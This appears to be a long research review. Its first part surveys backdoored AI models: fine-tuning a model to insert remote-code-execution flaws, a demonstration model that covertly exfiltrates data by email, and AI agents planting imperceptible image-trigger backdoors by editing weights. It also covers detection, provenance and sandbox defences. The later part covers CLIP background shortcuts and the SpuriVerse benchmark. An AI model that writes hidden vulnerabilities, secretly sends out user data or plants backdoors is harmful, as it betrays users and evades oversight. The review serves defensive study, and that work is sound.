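In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software-security company Semgrep, altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to Antipov (2026), in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?*, she first trained the model to use a different coding style, and it kept using that style even when she told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a vulnerability that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw kept appearing with new prompts and in unfamiliar subject areas.

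Ten examples is far fewer than the 750 or more that the credential-stealing backdoor in *SilentCall* needed, but that backdoor had to stay silent until a certain date. Antipov mentions no trigger for Paxton-Fear's model, which produced vulnerable code regularly. A model probably needs fewer examples to learn a habit than to learn when to suppress it, and a tester is more likely to notice a habit that isn't suppressed. Antipov gives no success rate, so the demonstration is better evidence that such an attack takes little effort than that it works well. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter, which agrees with most of Bowen and colleagues' fine-tuning results.

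David Kaplan, who leads AI security at the company Origin, had earlier built a model that stole data during drug-development work by sending it out through an email tool without telling the user. The malicious instruction did not come from a web page or document, so a filter on incoming text would not have caught it.

### Backdoors without any training

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Purdue University and Stony Brook University had AI agents plant backdoors in five small vision-language models by editing the weights directly, without fine-tuning. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Other researchers had already used this kind of editing, known as weight-space programming, to make a small model better at mathematics.

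Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content, and the backdoor made them rate such images as safe. The other two answer questions about documents, and the backdoor made them reply "1337" whatever the document contained. The trigger was a pattern that changed each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice.

In the moderation models, the trigger worked on 93% to 100% of the images they would not otherwise have called safe. Their scores on clean images changed by no more than two points. The attack also worked at least 95% of the time under moderation policies that the agents had not seen. On documents, the success rate was between 78% and 100%. The lowest rate was on a set of shop receipts, where most failures involved tall, narrow images. In those failures, the model always gave a garbled version of the attacker's answer instead of its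 original one. Tall images also caused most of the failures in moderation. Resizing may distort the trigger pattern. If so, a website that crops or recompresses uploads might weaken the trigger.

Each completed run cost less than $30 in agent fees, and those on moderation models took 1 to 2.5 hours. The final edits changed at most 0.023% of a model's weights. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight runs.

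The agents did no training, but they had 50 images to experiment with and received overall scores on another 50 that they couldn't see. The price also excludes the graphics processor. All five models have fewer than 5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a much larger one. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports a related result for a model that works as an agent, where editing fewer than ten neurons was enough.

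Many users compress a model before running it, by storing each weight with 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 or 32. This rounds the weights and could erase a small edit. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed the edited models and compared their answers on clean images with those of the original models, compressed in the same way. These are the results for four models that Opus 5.5 edited:

| Model | Attack success at 4 bits | Clean answers that match the original, 4 bits | Clean answers that match the original, 8 bits |
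|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 (moderation) | 100% | at least 98% | 98% |
| QwenGuard (moderation) | 0% | 98% | at most 5% |
| PaliGemma (documents) | 96% | 74% | 39% |
| Qwen2-VL (documents) | 0% | 78% | 2% |

At 8 bits, only ShieldGemma kept its backdoor. Dabholkar and colleagues conclude that compression either leaves the backdoor intact or ruins the model, although in their figures QwenGuard lost its backdoor at 4 bits and nearly all its clean answers stayed the same. Users couldn't rely on that, because in Qwen2-VL the trigger still spoiled every answer at 4 bits even though "1337" no longer appeared. The original models still worked after compression, so a downloaded copy that stops working at the same setting is probably not the original.

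### Why checks on training data miss an edited model

Huang and colleagues' search for poisoned pairs and the hash checks on web images both examine training data, so they can't detect a backdoor that an attacker inserts by editing a model's weights after training. Because this attack adds no training data, the original dataset can be clean and its records accurate even when the model has a backdoor.

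A defender has to look at the weights instead. If the original model is public, comparing the downloaded file with it reveals every changed weight. Mythos changed 13,829 of the 4.3 billion weights in the ShieldGemma copy it edited. If a file is advertised as an exact copy, any difference is enough to reject it. The comparison is less useful for a fine-tuned version, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, possibly most of them, and an attacker could hide a few edits among those changes.

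Dabholkar and colleagues also had an AI agent examine the weights without access to the original. It flagged every edited model and none of the clean ones. Microsoft also found that frontier agents could detect its neuron edits. These results are encouraging, but Dabholkar and colleagues had asked the attacking agents only to preserve normal behaviour and make the trigger reliable. They had not asked them to disguise their edits, so an attacker who expects an audit would probably be harder to catch.

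### Provenance records and signatures

A provenance record lists the data, code and parent model that went into a checkpoint and who made each change. A digital signature lets a user confirm that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since it was signed. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering in a model, and therefore calls for provenance standards and independent auditors. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that reverse engineering is irrelevant. It treats the problem as one of integrity but proposes similar remedies, namely documented lineage, reproducible training and tamper-evident files.

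If users check them, signatures would stop an attacker from passing off an edited file as the original developer's, but not someone who signs a backdoored model under their own name or takes over the developer's publishing account. Such takeovers have already happened with ordinary software. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Miasma, a worm whose operators hijacked publishing credentials in June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 software packages that carried supply-chain integrity signatures. These signatures identify the system that published a package, and the attackers were using that system.

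Plugin marketplaces for coding agents can tie a plugin to a reviewed version by its hash, but agents do not always check that the code they install matches that version. In September 2026, the company AIR Security disclosed that four major agents never made this check, as Trent reports.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* proposes that AI companies keep tamper-proof records of all their training data and prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model's weights. If a company also recorded a hash of the weights when training finished, checking it would immediately reveal a later edit like those in *TrojanMaxxing*. But the training data records would not show that a web page the company collected itself was poisoned.

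### Behavioural tests and limits on agents

A behavioural test can find a backdoor only if the trigger comes up. If a trigger occurs in a share $f$ of realistic tasks and always works, the chance that $n$ random tests reveal it is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If one coding task in 10,000 involved the Linux kernel, 1,000 tests would have about a 10% chance of exposing AISLE's backdoor. For the pattern in *TrojanMaxxing*, $f$ is practically zero because ordinary photographs don't contain it, so running more tests would hardly help. Testing works better for a company that knows exactly what it will use the model for. A kernel team that tried the model on its own files would have found AISLE's backdoor immediately.

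Limits on what an agent may do can prevent harm even when nobody has found the backdoor. If an agent runs in an isolated environment, has no passwords and can reach only approved websites, it can't fetch an attacker's script or send credentials away. Kaplan's model needed an email tool, so requiring a person to approve each message would have given the user a chance to stop it.

These limits don't help when a model causes harm through its assigned task. A sandbox wouldn't stop a model like Paxton-Fear's from writing vulnerable code, so a person or a separate tool has to review the code. Permission limits also wouldn't stop a moderation model from rating a dangerous image as safe. A second moderation model from an unrelated source would be a better safeguard, since a pattern made for one backdoored model is unlikely to work on another.

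### Demonstrations and confirmed attacks

Paxton-Fear, Kaplan, AISLE, and Dabholkar and colleagues all altered models themselves to show what was possible. No publicly confirmed attack seems to have harmed users through a backdoor stored in a model's weights.

Confirmed attacks on people who build with AI have used ordinary malicious code. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two releases of a Microsoft package for building agents stole login credentials as soon as Python started. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026 in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. Attackers may prefer this method because such code can run on every machine that installs it, while a backdoor in a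 model's weights works only when its trigger appears.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred. Banerjee points out that the most successful sabotage never becomes public, since victims are reluctant to publicise it and attackers have no reason to. Victims of backdoored weights may not even know they were attacked. A company whose coding agent wrote one vulnerable function would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake.

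## Background shortcuts in 194 CLIP-style models

CLIP-style models can also fail because of associations that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen polar bears on snow may be less reliable at recognising one on grass. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models for such shortcuts. Larger models were generally better at ordinary image recognition, but size made almost no difference on a test with two misleading cues at once. Earlier work had found that larger models rely less on backgrounds, so the two results need reconciling.

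### Why CLIP seemed robust

Image classifiers usually lose accuracy on pictures that come from a different source than their training data. Radford and colleagues compared accuracy on ImageNet with accuracy on seven other collections of natural images, and found that the gap was up to 75% smaller for zero-shot CLIP models than for ImageNet classifiers. When they fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labelled images, ImageNet accuracy rose 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the other collections fell slightly. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise found that fine-tuning on ImageNet made CLIP models less robust, although they kept part of their advantage.

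This advantage seems to come from OpenAI's training data rather than from the use of captions. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compared CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers trained on the same captioned ImageNet pictures. The two were about equally robust, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP's advantage held for natural changes in the images but not for artificial corruption.

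Most of the available tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers, so they could easily miss shortcuts that CLIP had learned from the web.

### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built the CounterAnimal test to look for CLIP's own shortcuts. They collected 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from the wildlife site iNaturalist, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The final set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

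The researchers chose the images using a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. (The letter gives the size of the vision transformer, with L, H, g and bigG larger than B, and the number is the width of each image patch in pixels.) This model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Across all the animals, its accuracy was 30 percentage points lower on the hard photographs. That gap is inflated because the researchers picked the backgrounds on which this model did worst. But every other working CLIP model they tested also did worse on the hard photographs, by 15.1 points for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

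ImageNet classifiers lost less accuracy than similar CLIP models, the reverse of the older finding. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues repeated the selection using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the backgrounds. The table shows the drop in accuracy from easy to hard backgrounds, in percentage points, for four models not used in either selection.

| Model | Drop when a CLIP model chose | Drop when an ImageNet model chose |
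|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ResNet-101, OpenAI CLIP | 19.1 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI CLIP | 16.5 | 17.1 |

The ImageNet models lost their advantage in the second test, while the CLIP models did about as badly as before. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP relies on shortcuts, but not that it is generally less robust than an ImageNet classifier.

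Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hard backgrounds were rare in web data. Among the 100 images in LAION-5B that best matched "ice bear", they counted 17 on snow and one on grass. For arctic foxes, however, they counted 23 on snow and 26 on grass, even though grass was the hard background.

The researchers' mathematical analysis suggests why contrastive training doesn't prevent these shortcuts. In a simplified setting with one object feature and one background feature, the trained model relies on the background if it is prominent, nearly always accompanies the right caption, and varies less than the object. They tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on pictures in which 80% of each class had the same background colour. The fine-tuned model was no more robust than an ordinary classifier, even when the captions named the colour.

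Larger CLIP models had smaller drops on CounterAnimal. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/16 dropped 20.0 points, ViT-L/14 dropped 16.0 and ViT-bigG/14 dropped 10.6. *From What to How* (2025) also found that larger CLIP models were better at telling real examples of a class from misleading look-alikes. More data alone helped much less. A ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-400M dropped 20.9 points, only 0.9 more than the one trained on LAION-2B, which has five times as many pairs. Filtering seemed more useful. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered dataset half the size of LAION-2B, dropped only 9.4 points.

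### Worst-group accuracy

Sarridis and colleagues tested nearly every model in OpenCLIP, a public collection, leaving out two that needed too much computing power. The models spanned 16 families and 24 training datasets and had between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters. The researchers tested them all zero-shot on ImageNet and on two tests of bias.

The task in CelebA is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is blonde. Gender is the misleading attribute, because blonde men are rare in the data. The task in UrbanCars is to tell whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The two misleading attributes are the background and an object beside the car, such as a traffic light or a cow. The UrbanCars images are composites of cars and objects pasted onto backgrounds, so every combination occurs.

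Average accuracy can hide a shortcut, since a model may do well whenever the cues agree with the right answer. Worst-group accuracy avoids this by dividing the test images into groups, one for each combination of right answer and misleading attributes, and taking the lowest accuracy in any group. If group $g$ has $n_g$ images and the model labels $c_g$ of them correctly, then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \frac{c_g}{n_g}$$

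UrbanCars has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups. Here are invented results for a model that leans on both cues, with 125 images in each group:

| Car | Background | Object | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Urban | Urban | 120 | 96% |
| Urban | Urban | Country | 115 | 92% |
| Urban | Country | Urban | 100 | 80% |
| Urban | Country | Country | 75 | 60% |
| Country | Country | Country | 120 | 96% |
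| Country | Country | Urban | 110 | 88% |
| Country | Urban | Country | 90 | 72% |
| Country | Urban | Urban | 50 | 40% |

The model labels 780 of the 1,000 images correctly, so its average accuracy is 78%. Its worst-group accuracy is 40%, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. That group consists of pickups and similar cars in a city with an urban object beside them.

### Model size stops predicting the result

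Sarridis and colleagues used Spearman correlation to measure how closely each property of a model tracked its scores. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they match completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
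| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

With two misleading attributes, knowing a model's size says practically nothing about its worst-group accuracy. ImageNet accuracy, which people often use to choose a model, is also a poor guide. These three models are within two points of each other on ImageNet:

| Model | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-SO400M-14-SigLIP-384 | 83.1% | 89.2% | 86.4% |
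| ViT-gopt-16-SigLIP2-384 | 85.0% | 85.8% | 73.6% |
| ViT-bigG-14-worldwide-378 | 83.0% | 86.0% | 31.2% |

Someone who tested only on ImageNet and CelebA would have had little reason to expect the third model's failure.

The 0.05 correlation with model size depends partly on the prompts. The main UrbanCars test used prompts such as "a photo of a sedan car". With 80 prompt templates instead, the correlation rose to 0.19. That is still weak, but with 194 models it is unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation with dataset size rose to 0.49.

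Large models also tend to differ from small ones in their training data and image resolution, so Sarridis and colleagues looked for models that differed only in size. They found 11 sets of such models, which gave 26 pairs. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, and the average change across all 26 was +2.6 points. On CelebA, it did worse in 16 pairs, with an average change of −0.6 points. On UrbanCars, the average change was −4.2 points, but the larger model did better in 12 pairs, worse in 13 and the same in one.

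The average overstates the harm of scaling for most kinds of model. In the nine pairs from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, the larger model scored 14.9 points lower on average, while in the other 17 pairs it scored 1.5 points higher. Even within the SigLIP families, scores did not fall steadily with size. At a resolution of 256 pixels, SigLIP 2 scored 82.4% at size B, 34.4% at size L and 50.4% at the largest size. The pairs also overlap, so one unusually bad model can lower the results of several comparisons. These results are good evidence that a larger model may be worse, but they only weakly support the claim that size itself causes the harm.

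Some of the variation is probably noise. Nearly all the published UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8%, which fits a test with 125 images per group. With so few images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4.5 points. A difference of a few points between two models could therefore be chance, though chance can't explain a fall from 82% to 34%.

A misleading accompanying object may weaken the link between model size and accuracy more than a misleading background does. The correlation between size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both agreed with the right answer, and 0.49 when only the background was misleading. It fell to 0.25 when only the object was misleading and to 0.16 when both were. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps when the context is right. That fits the overall decline, but it doesn't explain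 why a misleading background made so little difference.

Finer visual detail seemed to improve UrbanCars scores. In seven matched comparisons, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered scores by 6.8 points on average. Raising the image resolution improved them by 3.4 points on average, but the effect was inconsistent between models.

### Does curation explain a 25-point gap?

Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars. Those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the whole gap of about 25 points to curation, but their other results don't support this. These are the UrbanCars averages for datasets of similar size:

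| Approximate size | More curated dataset | Average | Less curated dataset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | MetaCLIP-400M | 47.5% | LAION-400M | 60.3% |
| 1 billion | DataComp-1B | 62.0% | CommonPool-1B | 62.0% |
| 2 billion | DFN-2B | 62.8% | LAION-2B | 62.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 billion | DFNDR-2B | 78.7% | CommonCrawl-2.5B | 54.1% |

Only the last pair shows a large benefit. DFNDR-2B adds dataset reinforcement to the filtering behind DFN-2B, and the two differ by 16 points. The architectures also differ. The DFNDR-2B models seem to be mostly from the MobileCLIP2 family, whose averages are nearly the same, while the CommonCrawl models in the matched comparisons are standard CLIP vision transformers.

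The other averages also mix architectures, so the first row does not prove that curation does harm. In matched tests, MetaCLIP-400M scored higher than LAION-400M with both ViT-B/16 (71.2% to 66.4%) and ViT-B/32 (54.4% to 52.0%). The supposedly unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B also scored higher than LAION-2B at both sizes. Its low average comes from larger models, which scored 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%. Curation may well help on UrbanCars, but its own effect is probably much smaller than 25 points.

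CounterAnimal supports filtering more clearly because Wang and colleagues could compare the same architecture across training datasets. The drop for ViT-B/16 was 20.0 points with LAION-2B, 16.1 with DataComp-1B and 14.4 with DFN-2B. On UrbanCars, however, the ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp-1B scored 61.2%, while the one trained on LAION-2B scored 67.2%.

### Reconciling the two studies

Wang and colleagues found that larger models helped and larger datasets hardly did, while Sarridis and colleagues found nearly the opposite. The results on dataset size conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies covered different ranges. Sarridis and colleagues included models trained on as few as 13 million pairs, which did very badly. For models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool datasets, average UrbanCars scores were 21.2% at 13 million pairs, 40.7% at 128 million, 62.0% at 1 billion and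 60.8% at 12.8 billion. Most of the improvement had come by 1 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues' main comparisons started at 400 million, when less improvement remained.

The findings on model size do conflict. Among models trained on LAION-2B, going from ViT-L/14 to ViT-H/14 reduced the CounterAnimal drop from 16.0 to 12.6 points but lowered UrbanCars worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 48.8%. The benchmarks differ enough that a model can easily improve on one and get worse on the other. CounterAnimal uses real photographs and compares two backgrounds for each animal, while UrbanCars uses pasted images, adds a second misleading cue and reports only the worst of eight groups.

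Scale also does not fix some weaknesses unrelated to backgrounds. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) evaluated 32 OpenCLIP models on spatial relations, counting, negation and time, which captions rarely mention. It concluded that reaching human performance by adding parameters or data would take an impractical amount of computing.

Sarridis and colleagues used only two bias benchmarks, one of them synthetic, and tested no proprietary models and none with more than 3.6 billion parameters. The trend from one misleading attribute to two rests on comparing faces with cars, so the subject of the images changed along with the number of attributes.

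The wording of the categories also matters. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) classified UrbanCars images using the names of specific car models, then grouped the answers into urban and country. With this method, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had a worst-group accuracy of 87.2%. In Sarridis and colleagues' test, models trained on OpenAI's data averaged only 48.7%. That average includes weaker models, but Rubinstein and colleagues got 64.8% even from a CLIP ResNet-50. A low score may therefore partly reflect vague category names.

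### Is the background really the cause?

A lower score on an unusual background doesn't prove that the model used the background. Flamingos against the sky, for instance, are also likely to be in a different pose from flamingos in water. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) presents a way to check which part of an image a prediction depends on.

Their method groups image patches with similar embeddings and blocks the model's attention to one group at a time. If the image's similarity to a caption is $s$ normally and $s_k$ with group $k$ blocked, the importance of that group is

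$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.30. Removing the bird lowers it by 0.08, to 0.22, and removing the water lowers it by 0.02, to 0.28. The bird therefore accounts for 80% of the combined drop and the water for 20%. Agarwal and colleagues compared the resulting map with an outline of the object to decide whether the object or the background caused each error.

They applied this to CounterAnimal with a ViT-B/16 CLIP model, which got 32.1% of the easy images wrong and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the images in each group. Background errors would then explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Far more errors came from confusing similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

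Rubinstein and colleagues examined the same question by cutting out each animal, placing it on plain grey and enlarging it. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The background could therefore explain up to about 43% of the gap in this model, though enlarging the animals may also have helped narrow it. In some other models, including a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, the gap barely changed.

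Agarwal and colleagues also built a test, COVAR. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 backgrounds, giving 33,000 images. They then made 11 more versions of each one by changing the object's size, viewpoint, position or orientation, or by cropping the image, for a total of 396,000 images.

Changing the background lowered the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. Some classes hardly changed, and others lost more than 50 points. By Agarwal and colleagues' measure, however, the background caused only 15.6% of the errors. The model got 47.8% of the edited pictures wrong, so these errors affected about 7.5% of the edited pictures, less than a third of the 23.8-point loss. The rest of the loss may come from objects that the editing model distorted, or from cases the measure misses, where the background tips a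 close decision. For example, a jaguar's body may provide most of the similarity to "cheetah" while the grass around it adds the last few hundredths. The 10% share for CounterAnimal is therefore probably too low, and a large part of the gap may still come from backgrounds.

The benchmark covered 18 CLIP variants. Shrinking the object hurt performance much more than moving it or flipping the image horizontally. For a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B, shrinking the object lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 32.6% and raised the background's share of errors from 15.7% to 30.2%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy more, to 30.3%, but barely raised the background's share of errors. Models may well rely on the background when an object is too small to recognise, but they can also fail without relying on it.

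Agarwal and colleagues agree with Sarridis and colleagues that increasing model size alone doesn't eliminate background shortcuts. When objects were shrunk, the background caused 35.5% of errors for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B and 32.7% for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. They recommend curated data, but its benefit depended on which dataset it was compared with. For ViT-L/14, the share was 30.2% with DataComp-1B and 29.6% with DFN-2B, both lower than with LAION-2B but close to the 30.1% with OpenAI's original dataset.

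### Removing the background

If a model relies on the background, an obvious remedy is to hide it. Rubinstein and colleagues used a segmentation model to outline every object, then had CLIP classify one of them on a grey background. To choose the object, they looked for the cut-out about which five CLIP models were most certain. They also tried using the right label to choose, which is impossible in practice but shows how well the method could work. These are results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14:

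| Test | Original image | Automatic choice | Choice using the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-9, average | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |

Waterbirds shows land and water birds pasted onto matching or mismatched backgrounds, and ImageNet-9 puts objects on backgrounds from other classes. The automatic method improved results on the first two tests but worsened them on the third. Results were much better when the label helped choose the object, so most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the right one.

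A cruder method can greatly reduce accuracy. Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, blacked out what an automatic procedure identified as background and discarded half of the image patches. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose by a relative 82.5%, which would take a model from 40% to 73%, but on ImageNet-9 it fell 70.0%. Average accuracy over eight datasets dropped from 79.9% to 48.2%.

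Zawish and Davy found a possible way to predict whether masking would help. On Waterbirds, background patches were more similar to "a photo of a bird" than the patches showing the bird. They suggest this is because birds vary a lot while water looks much the same in every picture, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' analysis. Zawish and Davy's test subtracts the object's average similarity from the background's and recommends masking only if the result is positive. It was right for seven of eight datasets, and guessing would do at least that well 3.5% of the time. But on one of those seven, worst-group accuracy was zero with or without masking. Excluding that dataset leaves six of seven correct and raises the probability to 6.3%.

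### Correcting or retraining the encoder

Other methods change the image's embedding rather than the image itself. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports an average improvement of 32.3% in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without retraining CLIP. The improvement was largest for ViT-B/32, at 44.6%.

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, retrained the image encoder. Their method uses the fact that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of an object part and a background part. They paste one object onto $K$ random backgrounds and average the embeddings:

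$$a \approx v_{\text{object}} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_{\text{background},k}$$

The object part is the same in every picture, while the differences between backgrounds average out, and their remaining variance shrinks in proportion to $1/K$. Zaazou and Thomas then train the encoder to embed the object close to $a$ on any background.

The new encoder was tested by fitting a classifier to Waterbirds training images in which every bird had its usual background, so the background predicted the label perfectly. Worst-group accuracy still exceeded 90%. The original CLIP model scored 51.3% zero-shot, but the difference overstates the benefit of retraining because no classifier was fitted for the zero-shot test. The method came close to its best result with cut-outs of only about 50 objects.

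The averaged embeddings were essential. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two arbitrary vectors, one per class, the encoder scored 90.2% on pasted images but only 11.7% on real photographs. It had learned to ignore backgrounds but lost much of CLIP's information about the objects. Even the full method covers only one broad kind of object at a time, such as birds or vehicles, so a developer would have to extend it to many more to build a general-purpose encoder.

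## Learned shortcuts in image chat models and their safety training

Image chat models learn shortcuts too, but people can ask them about anything, so researchers can't easily predict which misleading cues to test. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) identified 124 misleading associations by examining a strong model's mistakes. Medical researchers have since tested whether the picture affects the answer at all. Safety training can add other shortcuts. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that it had taught models to link the surface wording of a request with refusal.

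### Turning mistakes into 124 patterns

Sarridis and colleagues started their tests of CLIP-style models from a known cue, such as a city background. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions about real images from four public benchmarks, then narrowed down its errors.

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers the questions | 55,911 |
| Its answer is wrong | 11,225 |
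| GPT-4o attributes the error to a misleading association | 1,717 |
| Human annotators agree | 194 |
| Synthetic images confirm the cause | 124 |

In one pattern from the SpuriVerse test, someone holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a model answers that the weather is rainy. To check whether a feature like the umbrella caused an error, the researchers generated ten scenes with it and ten without, all with the same correct answer. They kept the pattern if the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max. The test has 1,364 questions, with 11 for each pattern: one uses the original image, and ten use the synthetic images that contain the misleading feature.

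With ten images per group, 30 points is a difference of three images, so some patterns may have passed by luck. A model that was right half the time in both groups would have a 13% chance of passing. If three such models made independent errors, the chance that at least one passed would be about 35%. That is close to the highest pass rate that luck alone would produce, and 64% of the candidates passed, so most of the patterns are probably real.

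Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example of how such an error happens in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*. Asked whether men pictured near scaffolding are assembling parts of a building, Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrongly answers yes. It bases its answer on the scaffolding and the men's clothes rather than on what the men are doing.

### Scores below random guessing

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models. The table gives the accuracy of eight of them on the original images, on the synthetic images and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

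| Model | Original images | Synthetic images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 21.0% | 24.6% | 64.0% |

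On the original images, every model scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, partly because the researchers included only images that GPT-4o had gotten wrong. GPT-4o was therefore bound to score low, and other models may give the same wrong answers. On the synthetic images, which are a somewhat fairer test, the 15 models still scored 30 to 50 points lower than on ordinary questions.

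Ye and colleagues later tested three open models with the answer options shuffled. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.5%, Llama 3.2 11B 39.8% and Gemma 3 12B 33.6%. No SpuriVerse scores for the leading models of 2026 seem to be public, so it is unclear whether they make fewer of these mistakes.

### Does ordinary accuracy depend on shortcuts?

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 70% of the patterns and tested them on a held-out 20%. They averaged the results over five different splits of the data and used the original images to measure accuracy on unseen patterns.

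| Training data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, unseen patterns | Qwen, ordinary questions | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen patterns | Llama, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original images | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic images | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% | 48.8% | 71.2% |

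Training on synthetic images more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen patterns, but Qwen then scored 14 points lower on ordinary questions, and Llama nearly 17 points lower. Yang and colleagues suggest that models normally rely on shortcuts to perform well, so discouraging shortcuts makes them worse overall. This makes some sense, because scaffolding usually means building work, and a model that ignored it would lose useful evidence.

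The training data was also narrow, though. The models trained for up to ten passes on about 870 synthetic images, which covered 70% of the patterns but only about 87 different questions. In every case, the answer that the misleading feature suggested was wrong. Ye and colleagues also noticed that more than 60% of SpuriVerse's right answers were option B. A model that had only learned to choose B would therefore do well on unseen patterns but lose accuracy on ordinary questions if their answers were more evenly spread.

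Other results suggest that models can rely less on shortcuts without losing as much accuracy on ordinary questions. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen on the original images, it gained 10 points on unseen patterns and lost nothing on ordinary questions, although Llama lost 7 points. They also tried a prompt that warned of misleading features and told the model to describe them before answering. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only 1.9 points, while Qwen improved on both.

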